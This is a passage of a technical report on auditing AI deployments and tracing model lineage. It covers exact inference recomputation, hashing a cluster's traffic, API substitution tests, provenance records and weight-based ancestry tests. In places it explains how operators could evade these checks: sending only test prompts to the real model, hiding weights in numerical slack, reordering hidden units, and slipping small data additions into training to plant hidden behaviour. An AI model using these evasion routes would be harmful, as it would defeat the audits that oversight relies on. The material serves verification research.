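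In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that auditors need not tolerate any difference. Most of the apparent noise is predictable if the operator records five things: the GPU model, the exact weights as deployed, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. When Cankaya held these fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except for some quantized models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

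The auditor doesn't need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of NVIDIA GPU round numbers. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from one part of a 4-billion-parameter model. It does not yet cover other makers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, a design most leading models use.

Operators can also remove some of the variation by using software that gives the same result at any batch size. An early version was about 20% slower, though DeepSeek reports little slowdown for its V4 models. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have adopted the approach. Results can still differ between types of GPU.

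With exact matching, the chance of catching a dishonest operator depends on how many records the auditor checks. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this comes to 96%. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do the arithmetic for such a sample in a day, or at least 30 processors if the overhead of imitating GPUs is included. But the 3,200 records come from 50 batches of 64 requests. If false records fill whole batches, the auditor has in effect drawn only 50 times, and the chance falls to 5%. Drawing each record from a different batch would fix this, and should be possible because Cankaya found that a result depends on the number of neighbouring requests, not their content.

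### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Recomputation can only test the logs that the operator hands over. If the operator produced those logs with model A but served customers a cheaper model, every record would pass. The auditor needs proof of which outputs were actually sent to customers, and it must be proof that can't be changed once the operator knows which records will be checked.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving an AI cluster, intended for treaties between rival states. Neither side would accept a monitoring chip from the other, and the researchers argue that nobody can yet inspect a chip well enough to rule out sabotage by a capable state. Their design therefore contains no processor that both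 sides have to trust.

A gateway sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message, sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, and hashes their contents in groups. When it needs random numbers, the operator and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them. The inspector receives only the hashes, over an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any computation, gives a copy to the operator, who can then confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The inspector can watch the operator's components in the same way.

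The operator stores the full traffic and notes which requests belong to each hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Months later, the inspector can pick that hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends both prompts and both answers to a separate facility, which reruns them on the declared weights without showing them to the inspector. If A's weights produce the same text and the text produces the same hash, A could have generated the traffic. If the operator had served the quantized version, an exact rerun of A should not match.

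Hashes of very short messages would reveal their contents, because the inspector could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing more packets together.

The designers also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cluster's cost, and sending several tokens per packet would greatly reduce the storage needed. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but the designers expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits per second.

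The largest remaining leak is through the answers. If the facility has to tolerate small numerical differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in them. In the worst case, the operator of a fully busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would also help here, because it would remove the need for that tolerance.

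The gateway also monitors only the cables attached to it, so its designers rely on others to guard the site against hidden radio links and extra fibres. They also don't address undeclared machines, which none of the methods in this section can find. An attestation or a hashed link can show what a known server is doing, but an operator with a second data centre unknown to inspectors can run a stolen copy of A there. Finding that site depends on intelligence agencies, customs records and electricity meter readings.

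### Testing a service from outside

A customer of a shadow API can't count on the operator to cooperate, so they have to send it questions and check whether the answers fit the advertised model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, exploit a quirk of language models, which are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model has its favourites. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five:

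T = (1/5) × the sum of tan(π(½ − p)) over the five questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This lets one revealing question strongly affect the result. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, which contribute nothing, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 current models, including close relatives such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. For the four advertised models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. This accuracy figure barely reflects false alarms, because honest service was only one of the 16 cases averaged for each model. At the 5% cut-off they used, about one honest service in 20 can be expected to fail, which would lower the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. An auditor should therefore repeat the test before accusing anyone.

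The test also compares behaviour, so a service that runs the right weights can still fail it. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to hidden instructions or settings caused this failure for some models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for operators who replace only a fraction of the answers, while allowing for honest differences in settings. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, but sees only text from the service. For each answer, the auditor adds up the differences between each token's surprisal (negative log probability) and its expected value under that model, then divides the sum by its standard deviation. Honest changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

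The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests never caught it in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared them under the same allowance for honest variation. The test did worst on a service that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but sometimes used the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform. When answers could run to 400 tokens, the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

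*API-TAIL* also treats 8-bit weights as an honest way to serve a model. That makes sense for customers who care about quality, but an auditor checking whether a server is running A's original files or an 8-bit version would need another method.

Miao and colleagues point out that an operator can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Questions that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise as tests, and *API-TAIL* draws many of its prompts from real conversations. A service can also pass a test and switch models the next day. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cover only the period of their tests, and four of the 17 services they identified have since shut down.

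## Records of a model's lineage

Even when an auditor knows exactly which weights a server is running, the hash of those weights does not show where they came from. The quickest way to find out is to read a record kept by the people who made the model. For each change to a model, a complete lineage record would contain:

- the parent model, or all the parents of a merge, identified by the hashes of their weights;
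- the data used, preferably also as a hash, so that nobody can swap it later;
- the training steps, including the code and settings;
- the person or automated system that made the change, with a signature.

With such records, an auditor could follow the law firm's contract model back to A and know whom to ask about each step. Most records today contain much less.

### Model cards and the base-model field

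A model card is a document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. Researchers proposed model cards in 2018, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026). Hugging Face displays the card as the text on a model's page, but uploaders don't have to write one, according to its *LLM Course documentation*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that half of the cards are shorter than about 240 words.

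Cards are free text, so software can't reliably extract a parent from them. They also often omit intermediate models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports a manual check of 500 cards, which suggested that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's actual parent. Many named only the original base model. If somebody fine-tuned the law firm's model again, such a card would name A but not the law firm's model.

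The base-model field is easier for software to use. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that an uploader enters the name of one parent, or a list of parents for a merge. The site then works out whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, or a quantized or fine-tuned version, unless the uploader has specified this. But the field is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies it.

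The field also holds a repository name instead of a hash, and the repository's owner can change or delete the files. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, drew a family tree of the models on the site and identified 33,870 with no parent, of which 1,612 had disappeared. Deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, left 3,038 references pointing to a missing page.

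### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies use a machine-readable version to find which of their products contain a faulty component. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two leading formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. Both are international standards that people now use for AI models too. A bill of materials for an AI model is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

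SPDX's *AI* profile requires one concluded licence for each AI package. Its *hyperparameter* entry records training settings such as the learning rate. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a SHA-256 hash of the model file, which lets an auditor tie the document to one particular set of weights.

A standard format doesn't help much if the information to fill it is missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects the information it can find in a model's repository and scores the result out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211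 contained more than placeholder text. Only 39% of the AIBOMs listed any datasets.

The field for training information was empty in every AIBOM. At least one of the 97,940 models very likely came with such information, so the tool probably doesn't look for it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may have affected which fields it filled. The fields they list also don't include a parent model or a hash of the weights, so a model could get a high score and still be untraceable.

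### A signed chain for model A

Signed build statements come closest to a complete lineage record. They were first used for ordinary software, where a company may want proof that a program was built from the published source code. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the two best-known frameworks, in-toto and SLSA. With in-toto, each party signs a statement about the step it carried out, and the owner of the process can specify who may perform each step and the order of the steps. SLSA sets graded requirements for protecting a build process and provides a format for recording it.

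Here is how the forms compare:

| Form | How it identifies the parent | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | In free text, if at all | The uploader, usually without a signature |
| Base-model field | By repository name | The uploader, usually without a signature |
| AI bill of materials | By name or hash, depending on the format and the author | Whoever generated it, who may have copied the model card |
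| Signed build statement | By hash | A named signer |

Suppose A's developer, the law firm and a hosting company each sign a statement about their own step. The hosting company has made a 4-bit version of the law firm's model. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| | Developer's record | Law firm's record | Hosting company's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights produced | 7c1e | 93b0 | 5d42 |
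| Parent's weights | None | 7c1e | 93b0 |
| Process | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization |
| Data | Hash of the training text | Hash of the contracts | None |
| Hash of the parent's record | None | e6a8 | 20f7 |

An auditor who finds the 4-bit model on a server can trace it like this:

1. Hash the weights, which gives 5d42, find the record for that hash and check the hosting company's signature.
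2. Look up the record for the parent, 93b0. Check the law firm's signature, and hash the record itself to confirm that it gives 20f7.
3. Do the same for 7c1e. The developer's record lists no parent, so the chain ends there.

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so no one can change an earlier record undetected. If A's developer later removed an embarrassing dataset from its record, the edited record would no longer hash to e6a8, and the law firm's link to it would fail.

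Each signature proves only that the signer made a claim, such as the law firm's claim to have started from 7c1e. It doesn't prove that any of the training took place. CoSAI accepts this limitation and recommends that users decide which signers they trust, then withdraw that trust from anyone who turns out to have lied. A's developer doesn't have to approve the law firm's record, so a stranger could name A as the parent of an unrelated model to benefit from A's reputation.

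### When one party leaves out a link

Suppose the law firm signs its weight files but publishes no statement of how it made them. The hosting company's record still lists 93b0 as the parent, and every signature is still valid. But the auditor can follow the chain only as far as the law firm. The remaining records don't show whether the firm fine-tuned A or trained its model from scratch.

If A's developer discovers a dangerous fault and searches the records for descendants, the search will miss the law firm's model. It will also miss the hosting company's version, even though that company did everything right, because a single omission cuts off every model further down the chain.

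A long chain is therefore less likely to be completely recorded than a short one. If 40% of people recorded the parent of their model, and they decided independently, a chain of three links would be complete about 6% of the time (0.4³) and a chain of five about 1% of the time. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 5% of the language models they analysed were at least five steps from the original model, and those were models whose links somebody had documented.

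CoSAI expects companies to encounter upstream models without attestations, and advises them to verify whatever they can in those cases. This is reasonable for a company choosing a model but risky for an auditor looking for disguised copies of A, because someone hiding a copy would also leave out the attestations.

The auditor could instead reject any model without a complete chain. This might work in a data centre under inspection, which runs a limited number of models. A public site that tried it would have to remove most of its collection. A dishonest firm could also get around the rule by signing a false statement that it had trained the model from scratch, since the signature would still pass every check.

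### Records made by the training system

One remedy is to have the training system create the record, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the firm's honesty. Spoczynski and colleagues built Atlas, an Intel Labs prototype unrelated to the Model Atlas, to do this. Atlas runs each training step inside a trusted execution environment, while software running alongside the training job hashes every input and output. At the end of the step, the software signs a record with a key generated in the protected hardware. For each input it could verify, the record includes the hash of that input's own record. The records go into a public log based on Sigstore's.

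If the law firm fine-tuned A under Atlas, it could not name a different parent, because the software would have hashed the weights that the job loaded. The firm could still fine-tune A elsewhere and bring the finished weights into Atlas, where they would appear as an input with no history. The missing history is much more useful to the auditor than a signed false record, because it shows where to start asking questions.

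Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. The two case studies involved fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. Tests on small models provide little evidence about the overhead of protecting a training run spread over thousands of GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues also describe weak support for attestation on GPUs as an obstacle, though newer GPUs have this support.

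CoSAI's guidance, which its board approved in September 2025, puts this sort of record at the highest of three maturity levels. At the basic level, developers sign their weights. At the next, they link each signature to those of the models and data they built on. At the highest, they sign detailed records of how they made the model, and users' software automatically checks these against a policy. A valid OMS signature doesn't identify a model's parents, because the OMS signing format was still at the basic level when CoSAI wrote the guidance. Signed lineage statements were planned for a later release.

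*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single chain of records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The most useful record for tracing is the one for quantized models, which contains hashes of the original and quantized versions, a hash of the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding error in every layer. An unusually large error in one layer could reveal that someone had tampered with the model during conversion. The proposal has no record type for fine-tuning or merging, so the law firm would have no standard way to describe its own step.

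Sharif submitted the text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, although its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status. The March 2026 version was due to expire on 2 October.

### How many models have records

Horwitz and colleagues studied Hugging Face in early 2025, when it had about 1.5 million models, and concluded that over 60% of the family tree was unknown, mainly because uploaders had not named a parent. This is the usual estimate of missing records, and Bin Adil and Aamir took their figure for models that declare no parent from the same study. The estimate predates Erfan and colleagues' July 2026 count of 2.9 million models on the site.

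The true share without a declared parent may have been higher, because Horwitz and colleagues found only 400,000 labelled links between models, enough for at most 27% of the models to have a declared parent. But developers trained some of the remaining models from scratch, and those have no parent to declare. Neither number measures missing records exactly, but by either one, an auditor who picks a model at random will probably find no recorded parent.

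Estimates of the share of models without a model card vary. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over half, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* put it at 33% a few months later. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* had found 36% in 2024, so the estimate of over half looks too high. However, the 2024 study also used a language model to read the cards, and concluded that about 60% of roughly 800,000 models had no card or one with no useful information about their origins.

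Lineage records for popular models have gaps too. MobileNet, an image-recognition model, has over 70 million downloads a month but only five documented fine-tuned versions, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

Software can fill in some missing entries in these records. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left blank more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse, which is how someone made the model from its parent, such as by fine-tuning. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and its configuration file, which popular software needs to load the model.

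Filling in the methods more than quadrupled the number of traceable chains, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper describes this as a 75.9% expansion, but 75.9% is the share of the final chains that were new. Because the new entries are predictions, they aren't evidence of what anyone did, but they can help an auditor choose which models to examine.

Configuration files can also record a model's lineage by accident. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, presumably the model it started from. An uploader could delete that line in a few seconds to hide the connection.

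Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. None of it mentioned any provenance method, which they define to include model watermarks, ancestry tests and proofs of training. They caution that a developer may use a method without mentioning it. A developer that had hidden a watermark in its weights might well prefer not to disclose it.

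### Checking a record against the training

An auditor can check some records by repeating the work. Merging two models takes little computation, so anyone with the parent models and the recipe can redo the merge and compare the results. Training a large model again would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of the training.

Proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, was meant for disputes over who owns a model. The real owner should have checkpoints from throughout the training, while a thief has only the finished weights. The owner hands over the checkpoints, data and settings, and a verifier reruns the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Because of rounding, the new weights won't match the reported ones exactly. The verifier therefore measures the error relative to how far the weights moved:

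error = (distance from the rerun weights to the reported weights) / (average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint)

A small error means that the declared data and settings really do lead from one checkpoint to the next.

The drawback is the amount of computation needed to rerun enough of the training. If checkpoints divide the training into 18 segments, rerunning two of them takes about 11% of the original computation and has an 11% chance of including a single false segment. Attackers can exploit this by falsifying only a few segments. Other published attacks construct fake training data that leads from one chosen checkpoint to another, so that even a rerun segment appears genuine.

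Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test that can cover every segment. They call the goal proof-of-training-data, because the developer has to show which data produced the weights. The test relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so for any piece of training text:

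memorisation = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on this piece)

This value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the piece of text, then gradually falls. The verifier samples 1% of the text from each segment and checks that the peaks occur at the expected checkpoints. Choi and colleagues faked checkpoints by blending two real ones, and the fakes lacked this pattern.

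To block fake training data, the developer has to compute a random seed from the hashes of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so a dishonest developer can't design a text for a particular point in training.

A thief who fine-tunes a stolen copy of A might claim to have trained it from scratch. To support this claim, the thief could train a new model for a while, save genuine early checkpoints, and then switch to A's weights. Choi and colleagues simulated a switch between two training runs. The weights jumped unusually far at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data used before it.

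The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any suspicious segments that the verifier reruns. The developer also has to save the checkpoints and seeds and fix the order of the data in advance. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and also checked the memorisation effect on public models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training.

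Secret additions to the training data are the hardest to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of text it has never seen. Large additions can be noticed because they move the weights further than expected. In the experiments, adding 50% more text of the same kind to a segment was noticeable, and so was adding 5% of computer code. A small addition to a few segments would go undetected, but could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

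The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can specify the data in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. A proof could therefore cover a leading model's early training but not everything done to it before release.

The verifier must also have access to the weights, data and code, which developers guard closely. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle keep these secret, but Casper and colleagues think they require too much computation for models with billions of parameters. They expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications. One could be clearing a developer wrongly accused of copying A, who would have good reason to show its checkpoints to a neutral expert. A thief would say that its checkpoints no longer exist, and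 the expert couldn't treat that as proof of theft because many honest developers don't keep theirs either.

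## Inferring lineage from the weights

Someone who copies a model can lose or forge its training records, but the weights still contain traces of their starting point. An auditor with white-box access to two models can look for those traces without the developers' help.

### Why descendants stay close to their parent

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. A huge number of different sets of weights predict text about equally well, and the one that a training run reaches depends on its starting weights. Two developers can therefore use the same architecture and data and still end up with weights that have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, because it starts from a finished model that already does most of what the new developer wants.

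Cosine similarity measures this closeness. It is 1 when two models' weight vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the models are unrelated. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent.

Someone who copies a model can hide this resemblance by reordering the network's internal units, the same method that defeats similarity-preserving hashes. Many of a model's weights are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each MLP in Llama 2 7B takes in 4,096 numbers, computes 11,008 intermediate values called hidden units, and combines them into 4,096 new numbers. If two hidden units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the MLP adds up the same contributions in a different order and gives the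 same output. But a program that compares the models position by position will then compare the weights of one unit with those of the other.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the hidden units of four public fine-tuned models. This lowered the cosine similarity between Llama 2 7B and its chat version by 0.993, to almost zero. In some architectures, a copier can also rescale units, for example by doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. *FNF* (2026), another fingerprinting study, warns that both tricks can defeat direct comparisons of weights.

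### A test of independent training

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the order of the hidden units as evidence of lineage. Their null hypothesis is that two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random values. It can hold even if both models were trained on the same text, or if one learned only from the other's outputs.

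The test relies on the fact that ordinary training treats all the hidden units in a layer alike. If A's random starting values had come in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Every reordering of A was therefore as likely to come out of A's training as A itself. This lets an auditor create fair comparison models without training any:

1. Measure how similar A is to the suspect, comparing units in the order in which the files store them.
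2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the suspect as the real A, add 1, and divide by 100. This is the p-value.

If the models are independent, the real A is equally likely to have any rank. If the suspect descends from A, unit 5 in A corresponds to unit 5 in the suspect, and shuffling breaks that correspondence. The real A then ranks first, and the p-value is 0.01. The guarantee against false matches depends on how A's developer trained A, but not on anything the suspect's developer did.

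With 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.01, which is too weak for screening many models. Zhu and colleagues' faster version pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar one in the suspect and checks whether the paired units have the same position. For a layer with h units:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h(h² − 1))

If five units pair up as 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. A standard formula converts each layer's r into a p-value, and Fisher's method combines these p-values by adding their logarithms.

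Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, near the smallest number the software could represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. The test also linked Miqu, the model leaked on 4chan, to Llama 2 70B, consistent with its reported lineage.

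Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and Meta had trained the original Llama separately.

A copier who shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning will usually escape the exact test. Zhu and colleagues' robust version handles this using the structure of Llama-style MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two values, the "gate" and the "up" value. The model will stop working properly unless both are reordered together. The auditor runs some text through both models, matches their units first by gate values and then separately by up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree for a descendant, whatever order its units are in.

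The robust test has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost as evenly as true p-values. It also worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced single MLPs in a descendant with wider ones trained from scratch to imitate them, and even the replacement MLP matched the original.

The robust test can also compare models of different shapes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers the smaller model had probably kept. There were 896 possible pairs of layers and the cut-off was 0.0001, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. However, neither version of the test can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings.

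### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury avoid the matching of hidden units altogether. Their method works on residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input. Nearly all current language models have this design. The auditor needs both sets of weights but doesn't need to run either model:

1. For each block, multiply the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights. Each entry of the product M sums over all the hidden units, so their order makes no difference. Rescaling cancels out too.
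2. Subtract the average of M's diagonal entries from each of those entries. With d for the number of rows, tr(M) for the sum of the diagonal, and I for the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this gives R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I.
3. Write R as one long vector and scale it to length 1. This is the block's signature.
4. Compare every block of one model with every block of the other by cosine similarity, giving less weight to blocks with an unusually weak diagonal. Find the best one-to-one matching of blocks and average its scores.
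5. Call the models related if the average is higher than for any independently trained model in a reference set.

"Centred" refers to the subtraction in step 2. Training gives all residual networks a similar pattern along the diagonal, so unrelated models would look slightly alike without it. Centring cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Thakur and Khoury tested the method on 52 pairs of small residual MLPs and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 1.0 means that the two groups didn't overlap. These are the average scores for the language models:

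| Relation to the original | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The test treats distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, which is correct for a test of descent. But some developers initialize a student with part of the teacher's weights, which makes it a descendant as well. Zhu and colleagues' robust test linked DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 with a value of about 10⁻⁶³.

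Plain cosine similarity also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets, which makes the new method's perfect score less impressive. The signatures did better only after shuffling and rescaling, when cosine similarity fell to 0.80 on the small MLPs and the signatures stayed at 1.0. The 24 unrelated pairs of language models also came from only eight independently trained originals, three of which were the reference models.

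Among public models with Llama 2's architecture, two descendants scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The scores clearly separate related from unrelated models, but with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the p-value can't be below 1 in 8.

### Sampled fingerprints and merge recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, screens suspect models faster than if it had to download each one in full. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads only 100 to 300 MB, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from every matrix. It chooses their positions by hashing the matrix's role and layer number, so it samples the same positions in models of the same shape.

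The tool then compares four features of the suspect with those of 37 foundation models in its database:

- how widely the weights are spread in each layer, drawn as a curve from the first layer to the last;
- the small vectors that rescale values between layers;
- the sampled weights themselves, by cosine similarity;
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't change when someone reorders the units.

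A formula turns these into a probability of descent. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive. If it can't compute a feature, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't count for or against the suspect model.

The tool identified the right parent for all 13 descendants in the benchmark, including fine-tuned models and models with extensive further training. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.943 and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66, so none of the 107 comparisons between unrelated models came close to a false match. The tool did miss the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers built by stretching a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It reported no match because the layer counts differed.

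modelDNA can also recover the proportions of a merge, because sampling preserves averages. Suppose that one weight is 0.40 in A, 0.10 in B and 0.25 in the merged model. A's share is then (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or one half. Real merges may have more parents and some noise, so the tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights at once.

Parents that are fine-tuned versions of the same model are difficult to separate, because their weights are nearly identical. The tool therefore requires the shares to add up to 1 and subtracts the common ancestor's weights from everything:

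merge − ancestor ≈ β₁ × (parent 1 − ancestor) + β₂ × (parent 2 − ancestor)

Subtracting the ancestor's weights from each parent's leaves only the change made by fine-tuning, and the two parents' changes usually point in very different directions. β₁ and β₂ are the parents' shares, and the ancestor's share is 1 − β₁ − β₂.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the results against merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B blends two models in proportions that vary by layer. For its attention weights, which control how the model relates words to each other, the recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. The published shares for Monarch-7B are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

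Yet the tool did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. Using all three parents removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent, and the tool requires 30%. Ordinary fine-tuned models can reach about 25% by chance, so a lower cut-off would mislabel some of them as merges. The tool is better at measuring each parent's share of a known merge than at detecting whether a model is a merge.

The auditor also has to supply the list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. That share reflects common ancestry, but a reader could easily mistake it for a record of how the model was made.

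### Rebuilding a family tree

The tests described so far are symmetric, so they can't show which of two related models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, the 2024 study that also counted missing model cards, links models whose weights are close. It then uses the shape of the weight distribution to guess which model in each linked pair came first.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, which infers lineage from the probabilities that each model assigns to texts chosen by the auditor, not from the weights. Some APIs provide these probabilities. The method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and that models later derived from it inherit most of that improvement.

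Suppose someone fine-tunes the law firm's contract model again, this time on tax rulings. The auditor takes examples of both tasks and measures how much the average log-probability per token changes between each pair of models. If one model is the other's parent, exactly one task should improve and the rest should stay the same. The score for each possible link is:

score = (largest change) − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

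With invented numbers:

| Possible link | Contracts | Tax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → tax model | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| Law firm's model → tax model | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tax model → law firm's model | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The law firm's model gets the highest score as the tax model's parent. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models to test this. With the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. With other examples of the same tasks, its accuracy fell to 56%, and to 23% on the trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, where naming the original model as every model's parent would have been right 33% of the time.

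Weights are a much better guide to which models are linked. In the same experiment, a tree based on the distances between weights recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent. TRACE-Edge also assumes that the auditor knows every task used for fine-tuning and has every model in the tree, and it can't represent merges. These conditions may hold when a company audits a contractor, but they rarely will on a public hub.

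The tests need quite different things from the auditor:

| Test | Access | Can compare different shapes? | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact | Both sets of weights | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust | Both sets of weights, and text to run through them | Yes | No |
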